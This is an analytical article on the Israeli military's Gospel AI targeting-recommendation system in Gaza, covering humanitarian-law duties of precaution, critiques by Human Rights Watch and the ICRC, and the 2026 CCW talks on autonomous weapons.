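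Legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey make the argument most directly in *The ‘Need’ for Speed* (2024). They argue that staff who have no time to examine a target closely cannot do everything feasible to verify it. They also find it hard to reconcile constant care for civilians with a goal of generating as many targets as possible. A long list of targets may itself lead to more strikes, they add, because people tend to act even when doing nothing would produce a better result.

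Some of Bo and Dorsey's evidence has little to do with AI. They quote an Israeli source who said forces sometimes shelled a wide area around a mobile phone's rough location, killing civilians, to save the work of pinpointing it. If a more precise location was feasible, the shelling was a failure of precautions whether or not software had suggested the target. Bo and Dorsey accept that speed is a problem with or without AI. Their argument is weaker when they apply Lavender's 90% accuracy figure to the IDF's systems in general.

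The word "feasible" gives commanders some latitude. Troops under fire cannot check as much as planners choosing from a bank of targets. But +972 Magazine's sources said that no military activity took place in most of the homes the IDF bombed, so in many cases there may have been time to wait. Ori Schwarz, a sociologist who interviewed Israeli reserve officers for a 2026 case study in the journal *Big Data & Society*, cites 2019 Israeli press reports that the IDF had changed its procedures to allow strikes on targets months after producing them, without further examination. If that practice continued into the war, it would be hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, since a building's use and occupants can change within days.

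### The Red Cross and the duty of constant care

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop IHL, had already raised similar concerns. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) sets out the views of an ICRC military adviser and an ICRC legal adviser on decision-support systems. Klonowska's survey lists it among the responses to Israel's use of AI, but the article appeared on 24 October 2023, more than five weeks before the +972 investigation, and does not mention the Gospel.

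Stewart and Hinds argue that a faster tempo often creates more risk for civilians. They cite the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The US commander blamed it partly on a lack of time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning when people come and go around a target. Computers cannot speed up that observation, because civilians create the pattern in real time. Advocates of AI reply that faster analysis leaves more time to watch and wait before a strike. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because people also need time at earlier stages to understand the situation and consider alternatives.

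They also warn that errors compound when one algorithm's output feeds into another. If a mistranslated phone call raises the scores of both the caller and the caller's house, an analyst could take one mistake for two pieces of evidence. One of Schwarz's interviewees said that the Gospel would not accept a target without two independent sources. This safeguard works only if the sources do not share the same mistake.

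The ICRC does not oppose decision-support systems as such. Its paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* states that they must augment human decision-makers, not replace them. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024), an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, proposes constraints on their design and use so that people still make the legal judgments. Stewart and Hinds accept that such tools could help commanders gather information and reduce risks to civilians. These positions concern decision-support systems in general and do not assess the Gospel. The ICRC usually raises alleged violations confidentially with the responsible party, so its public silence about a particular system would not imply approval.

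The duty of constant care may also cover how a military collects data and builds its targeting tools before an attack, because the Protocol applies the duty to "military operations", a broader term than "attacks". Asaf Lubin, a US-based law professor, has argued elsewhere that the duty should protect civilians' data in war. In the Lieber Institute's *Military AI and the War in Gaza* (2024), Lubin and Omar Yousef Shehabi wrote that the scale of civilian casualties made a strong initial case that Israel's AI tools were not calibrated to minimise civilian harm. But if commanders had set high casualty limits, even a well-calibrated tool could have contributed to the same toll. Their call for a public record of how the tools work is easier to defend, because without one nobody outside the IDF can test their claim about calibration.

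Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, also think that biased systems are more likely to undermine the rules on precautions than any other part of the law. They argue that bias appears in subtler ways than policy debates suggest.

### Human Rights Watch's analysis

In September 2024, Human Rights Watch published the most detailed legal assessment of the Gospel by a human rights group. It thought the system probably relied on "positive unlabelled learning", in which engineers give an algorithm some confirmed examples, such as known weapons stores, along with many buildings whose status is unconfirmed. The algorithm then looks for buildings that resemble the confirmed examples.

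Under Article 52, an analyst must ask what a place contributes to military action, not what it resembles. One of Schwarz's interviewees pointed out that software might rank a location highly because several militants visit it, when it is simply a good restaurant. Human Rights Watch also objected to the category of power targets, because IHL does not recognise a building's psychological value as a reason to attack it. A tower block can be lawfully attacked only if it is a military objective and the attack satisfies the rules on proportionality and precautions.

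Human Rights Watch's main conclusion was that if Israeli forces acted on recommendations from the Gospel or Lavender without sufficient scrutiny or additional information, and civilians were harmed, they would be violating the laws of war and might be committing war crimes. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the IDF used the tools, or how far the IDF combined them with other intelligence, and it had less information about the Gospel than about Lavender. Its analysis therefore identifies a serious legal risk but does not establish that any particular strike based on a Gospel recommendation was unlawful.

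### The case for such tools

Some lawyers argue that AI can help a military comply with international humanitarian law. Opinio Juris' *De-Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that modern forces collect more data than they can understand, and that using AI to sort it is "arguably necessary, when feasible" to meet their legal obligations. The argument has a basis in the rule on precautions. For example, software could make a better precaution feasible by finding, among millions of intercepted calls, one showing that a family has moved into a building.

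Megan Ezekannagha, a fellow at the Strauss Center in Texas, makes a related claim about counterfire, the practice of striking enemy artillery. In the center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War*, she argues that AI can strengthen compliance with the law by improving target validation. The comparison with Gaza is limited because it is much easier to establish that a gun that has just fired is a military objective than to decide whether a junior militant's home may be bombed.

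One of Schwarz's interviewees said he had compared an AI system with intelligence officers in a live experiment and found that the AI was correct more often. He said that if he had bombed on the officers' advice, "I would bomb more innocent people." Schwarz gives no figures from the test. Even if the result is right, it concerns only the identification of targets. When a system correctly identifies a militant's house, a commander must still decide whether killing the family inside would be excessive.

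### Whether AI or policy caused the harm

Scholars who hold policy mainly responsible can point to decisions that needed no algorithm. According to +972 Magazine, IDF spokesperson Daniel Hagari said on 9 October 2023 that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". The IDF also largely stopped "roof knocking", its practice of firing a small warning munition before the main strike. In *Algorithmic targeting*, a paper for the Belgian research group GRIP, Ismailovic (2025) argues that people had set the acceptable level of civilian deaths independently of AI. Sylvia thinks the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, but likewise blames any failures of accuracy or discrimination "solely on human choices".

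Branislav Radeljić, a researcher in Montreal, puts much more weight on the technology. Radeljić (2026) uses "genocide by algorithm" to describe opaque systems that automate and rationalise mass violence. "Automate" is too strong for the Gospel on the available evidence, since people chose the limits and approved the strikes. "Rationalise" is more plausible. A critic quoted in a later +972 Magazine article on Lavender said AI gives people a rationale for an agenda they already had.

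Schwarz develops that idea into the best-supported argument that AI mattered. He asks why a military would need software that makes fine distinctions if the result was the destruction of whole neighbourhoods. His answer is that the IDF loosened its interpretation of IHL but did not abandon it, so each airstrike still needed a file linking a specific person or building to an armed group. Analysts could not have produced enough files for bombing on that scale without AI, which allowed the IDF to give a separate justification for each of thousands of strikes, even though together they flattened entire areas.

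On this account, a system that never misidentified a target could still contribute to mass civilian deaths. The law is also limited here, because the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately and does not cap total civilian deaths. If commanders order 1,000 strikes and expect five civilian deaths from each, they expect 5,000 deaths in all, but a lawyer reviewing a single strike would consider only the five expected from it.

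Schwarz does not claim that AI was necessary for the killing, and some of his evidence suggests that the demand for targets came first. He cites an Israeli press report that the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, criticised the military's chief of staff for striking only 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours. When he was told that the military did not have 5,000 targets, Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care." So even with the Gospel, the IDF was initially short of targets. The IDF could also find more without AI. A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that every building in Gaza had some connection to Hamas, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could do so.

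Policy could also affect targeting through the software's settings. One of Schwarz's interviewees said that analysts normally would not investigate a Gospel suggestion that scored below 80%, but that in wartime users could choose to. A commander can therefore get more targets from the same system by allowing review of lower-scoring suggestions.

An analyst quoted in The Washington Post's investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, thought that looser casualty limits, faster targeting and doubtful accuracy had together raised the death toll. It is hard to divide the blame among such causes. Suppose, for example, that a military carries out 100 strikes that kill one civilian each on average. If AI triples the number of strikes, 300 civilians die. If looser limits instead raise the average to four deaths per strike, 400 die. If both happen, 1,200 die. The two changes would add 200 and 300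 deaths separately but 1,100 together, and the extra 600 cannot be assigned to either one alone. Nobody outside the IDF has the figures to do even this calculation for Gaza, and Ismailovic concludes that it is impossible to say whether the destruction would have been the same without AI.

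## Whether autonomous weapons rules cover systems that only recommend

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an airstrike no matter how the attacker found the target. Many governments also want new rules for autonomous weapons, and diplomats had been discussing them for about a decade when the Gospel became widely known. Those rules would not automatically apply to software that suggests a building as a target and leaves the attack to people.

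### Why the Gospel falls outside the usual definition

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that can attack without further human action, which the Gospel cannot do. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in its statement *Use of automated targeting system in Gaza* that the Gospel "is not an autonomous weapon". It added that the system's reported use raised "grave concerns", including about automation bias and human control. The coalition had an interest in calling the Gospel an autonomous weapon, which makes its concession more credible.

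To see where the boundary lies, suppose software flags an apartment block as a weapons store. In one arrangement, an analyst studies the images and intercepted calls and checks whether families still live there before accepting or rejecting the suggestion. In another, the analyst clicks "approve" within seconds without looking at the evidence. In a third, the system launches a strike after ten minutes unless the analyst stops it.

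One way to tell these apart is by what happens if the analyst falls asleep. The strike waits if it needs the analyst's approval, whether that approval is normally careful or instant. If the analyst only has a stop button, the strike goes ahead, so that system is an autonomous weapon under the usual definition even though someone is supervising it. The ICRC's proposals fit this reading. In its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, the ICRC asked that users of autonomous weapons be able to supervise them and switch them off where feasible, which would make no sense if an off switch were enough to stop a weapon from being autonomous.

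Instant approval is harder to classify. It counts as decision support because a person has to act, but for the people in the apartment block the result is the same as if an operator could stop an autonomous weapon and didn't. The ICRC warned that someone who attacks solely on a decision-support system's output serves as "a human rubber stamp". Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, also from 2025, went further and argued that strikes based on nominal approval "do not sit far from" strikes by an autonomous weapon.

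Neither the IDF nor the intelligence sources who criticised the Gospel said it would strike automatically unless a person stopped it. They disagreed about whether its reviewers studied the files or approved them with little scrutiny, and this may have varied between shifts. A definition of autonomous weapons based on what a machine can do would miss that difference, because the software is the same in both cases.

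The software's role can also change. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that a military could connect a decision-support system to an armed platform that attacks whatever is on the list. In the apartment example, engineers would only have to change what happens when the ten minutes run out.

### What depends on the classification

The ICRC has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021, two years before the Gospel investigation. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. It would also limit how long these weapons operate, over what area, and how many attacks they make.

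An apartment block is not military by nature and can become a military objective only because of how someone uses it or intends to use it. The ICRC's limits would therefore stop an autonomous weapon from attacking family homes of the kind the Gospel reportedly recommended, but would not stop a pilot from bombing the same homes after an analyst approved the recommendation, if the strike complied with existing law.

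For decision-support systems, the ICRC emphasizes that humans should make the legal judgments. It also thinks armed forces should consider designing such tools specifically to protect civilians, for example by alerting troops to people nearby.

A treaty that strictly limited weapons that strike unless a person stops them, but did not address instant approval, could encourage militaries to avoid the limits by adding an "approve" button and assigning someone to press it. The treaty would still have some value, because a person who must approve a strike can refuse. But it would not guarantee that the person had the time or information to decide whether to refuse.

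### Narrow talks, wider talks or separate rules

Brianna Rosen, who researches AI and national security, argued that the debate had focused on the wrong question. Diplomats were asking whether a machine may attack without human approval, while the reports from Gaza raised the question of how meaningful that approval is when a machine has proposed the target. Her criticism accurately describes where diplomats had put their effort, but the two questions are connected because weapons that attack on their own and systems that only recommend targets can use the same target-finding software.

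Supporters of narrow weapons talks can argue that a treaty needs a definition states can agree on. Militaries use AI for many tasks, such as logistics, translation and maintenance, and a government that might accept limits on machines that attack by themselves may refuse limits on how its intelligence officers analyse data. This matters especially in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, because its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement.

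In *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (2024), published in The Ploughshares Monitor, the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares explained that decision-support systems are outside the remit of the CCW's expert group because states do not regard them as weapons. It cited a Lieber Institute article of 2 February 2024, in which several academics argued that the Gospel "should be considered as a means of warfare" because it is a military system that facilitates operations. Project Ploughshares reasoned that such systems would then fall within the scope of the CCW, so states could in theory expand the expert group's talks to include them.

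That argument would remove one objection but not the main obstacle. Calling the Gospel a means of warfare would not make it autonomous, and states would still have to agree by consensus to discuss it. The Ploughshares Monitor expected opposition from Russia and so thought the CCW poorly suited to dealing with either these systems or autonomous weapons. It proposed that states at least share their views on decision-support systems there.

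The Gospel's classification could matter sooner for legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful before using it. The ICRC treats how a state uses weapons as part of its "method" of warfare, and says that states should review AI systems that influence that use. Lawyers can therefore agree that Israel should have reviewed the Gospel even if they disagree about whether it is a means or a method. The duty to conduct reviews comes from Additional Protocol I, to which Israel is not a party, and whether the duty is also customary law is disputed.

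Human Rights Watch favours addressing decision support separately from autonomous weapons. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) leaves out autonomous weapons, for which the group wants a separate treaty, and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". States would keep the moratorium until they had rules to ensure, among other things, that systems work at a speed and scale users can mentally cope with, and that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice.

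Those conditions directly address instant approval, but the word "basis" leaves room for dispute. The IDF could reply that the basis for a strike is the analyst's own finding and that the analyst used the Gospel only to decide where to look. To apply the moratorium, someone would have to establish how much independent work the analyst did, which outsiders have been unable to do for Gaza.

Stop Killer Robots also wants both a treaty on autonomous weapons and further rules for other tools. It told the UN that many of the principles developed for autonomous weapons would need to be extended to those tools, with adaptations. Governments would then not have to choose between a narrow treaty and a response to Gaza, but they would have to reach at least two agreements when they have struggled to begin negotiating one.

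### The REAIM summits

Since 2023, governments have also met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover military AI in general, so their scope includes systems like the Gospel. The Ploughshares Monitor suggested in spring 2024 that such newer discussions might be a better place than the CCW to address AI in targeting.

The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. A third followed in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The summits' texts are not binding, so endorsing one does not legally require a government to change how it selects targets or to disclose its methods.

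Human Rights Watch credited REAIM and similar initiatives with raising awareness and identifying shared concerns. But it criticised their "high-level and abstract language" and warned that a general commitment to responsibility could obscure states' existing duties under international law. For example, a government could endorse the responsible use of AI without saying how long an analyst must spend on a file.

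The Hague summit took place before the Gospel investigation, so the process did not begin as a response to it. The Seoul summit came a few months after the Lavender investigation, but the timing alone does not show that reports from Gaza shaped the summit's text.

### Two sets of General Assembly resolutions

The UN General Assembly has dealt with autonomous weapons and other military AI in separate resolutions. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year in a row, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and voting for one does not commit a government to any particular treaty.

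The resolution concerns a category of weapon that does not include the Gospel, so that vote was not a verdict on it. Support for a treaty was also widespread before the war in Gaza could have done much to increase it. In its statement on the Gospel, the campaign noted that more than 100 countries had already called for one.

The General Assembly's resolutions on AI in the military domain are more relevant. It adopted the first, resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, on 24 December 2024. The Assembly recognised the importance of dialogue on the subject, noted an earlier decision by world leaders to keep assessing the risks, and asked the Secretary-General to collect views, with a focus on uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution came more than a year after the Gospel investigation and eight months after the one on Lavender,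 but the timing alone does not show that either investigation prompted it.

The UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (5 June 2025) summarises the opportunities and challenges that governments described in their submissions, but does not present their views as an agreed position. Other organisations also submitted views, some of which explicitly draw on events in Gaza.

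Stop Killer Robots told the Secretary-General that it was "horrified" by reports of Israel's use of decision-support systems in Gaza, and doubted that such uses could meet the resolution's definition of responsible AI. It cited the Lavender investigation for the claim that these systems suggested human targets. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* listed decision support in the use of force as one of three pressing areas. The ICRC did not name a country or a system in its warning about rubber-stamping, so the warning cannot count as a response to the Gospel, even though it matches criticism of that system.

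A second resolution, 80/58 of 1 December 2025, led to informal exchanges between governments and other organisations in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch made its call for a moratorium in its briefing for that meeting. In the briefing, it named both the Gospel and Lavender as systems that draw inferences from data, and referred to its earlier research on the digital tools Israel used in Gaza. The case had therefore reached the UN discussion, at least through a campaigning organisation.

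To show how human review can fail, Human Rights Watch cited the reported 20-second checks of people whom Lavender had marked, but it gave no comparable example for the Gospel. By 2026 it was also citing cases from other wars, including reports that US forces attacking Iran had used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's Claude language model, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Gaza had become one of several reasons to discuss AI in targeting, which makes its separate influence harder to measure.

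### The 2026 Review Conference

A binding agreement on autonomous weapons seemed closest in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but its talks had a narrow subject from the start. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that CCW members met from 15 to 17 November 2023 and told the expert group to continue its work on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The Gospel investigation appeared two weeks later, so it cannot have influenced that mandate. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript.

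The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to make the next decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

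Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". The words "in practice" could cover a weapon that officially attacks buildings but is used by a military to kill the people inside. This resembles the complaint about strikes on family homes in Gaza, but Türk's proposal applied only to autonomous weapons.

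By the middle of the week, a large majority supported binding rules. The 98 states counted in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* would make up about three-quarters of the treaty's 128 members if all of them belonged to it. The campaign's broader count was 130 countries worldwide. Edwards reported that the campaign counted only about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Under the consensus rule, however, any one of them could block a decision.

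Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the closed negotiations. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, so he judges the outcome as a disappointed supporter of a treaty. He reports that by Thursday evening, delegates had added alternatives to the word "negotiate" to the draft. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the commitment to a protocol and accepted an instrument that might contain both binding and non-binding elements.

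At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed. States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the talks will run until 2028 and that states did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal that year. Her optimism has some basis, because the members could still turn the instrument into a binding protocol. But this would again require consensus,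 and the governments that resisted a commitment in 2026 could do so again.

Løvold and the activists quoted by ABC News blamed both the United States and Russia. Løvold wrote that the two countries had steadily weakened the text, but he attributed the final objections to Russia. He did not describe any Israeli intervention. The main evidence that Israel opposed a binding instrument is therefore the campaign's list of opponents, and these accounts do not link that opposition to a wish to protect the Gospel.

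There is little sign that the Gospel affected the conference's outcome. The agreed wording, as these reports quote it, does not mention Gaza or decision support. The nearest reference came from Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, who said after the conference that "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle" was already in use on the battlefield. Her phrase includes systems like the Gospel, which the campaign had earlier distinguished from autonomous weapons, but it was not in the text that states agreed.

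The conference also weakens the argument that keeping the talks narrow helps them succeed, because states left out decision support and still could not agree to negotiate. Including it would probably not have helped, since the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW. A willing majority could write rules there without Russia's consent, but the rules would bind only the states that joined and would cover systems like the Gospel only if the drafters included them.
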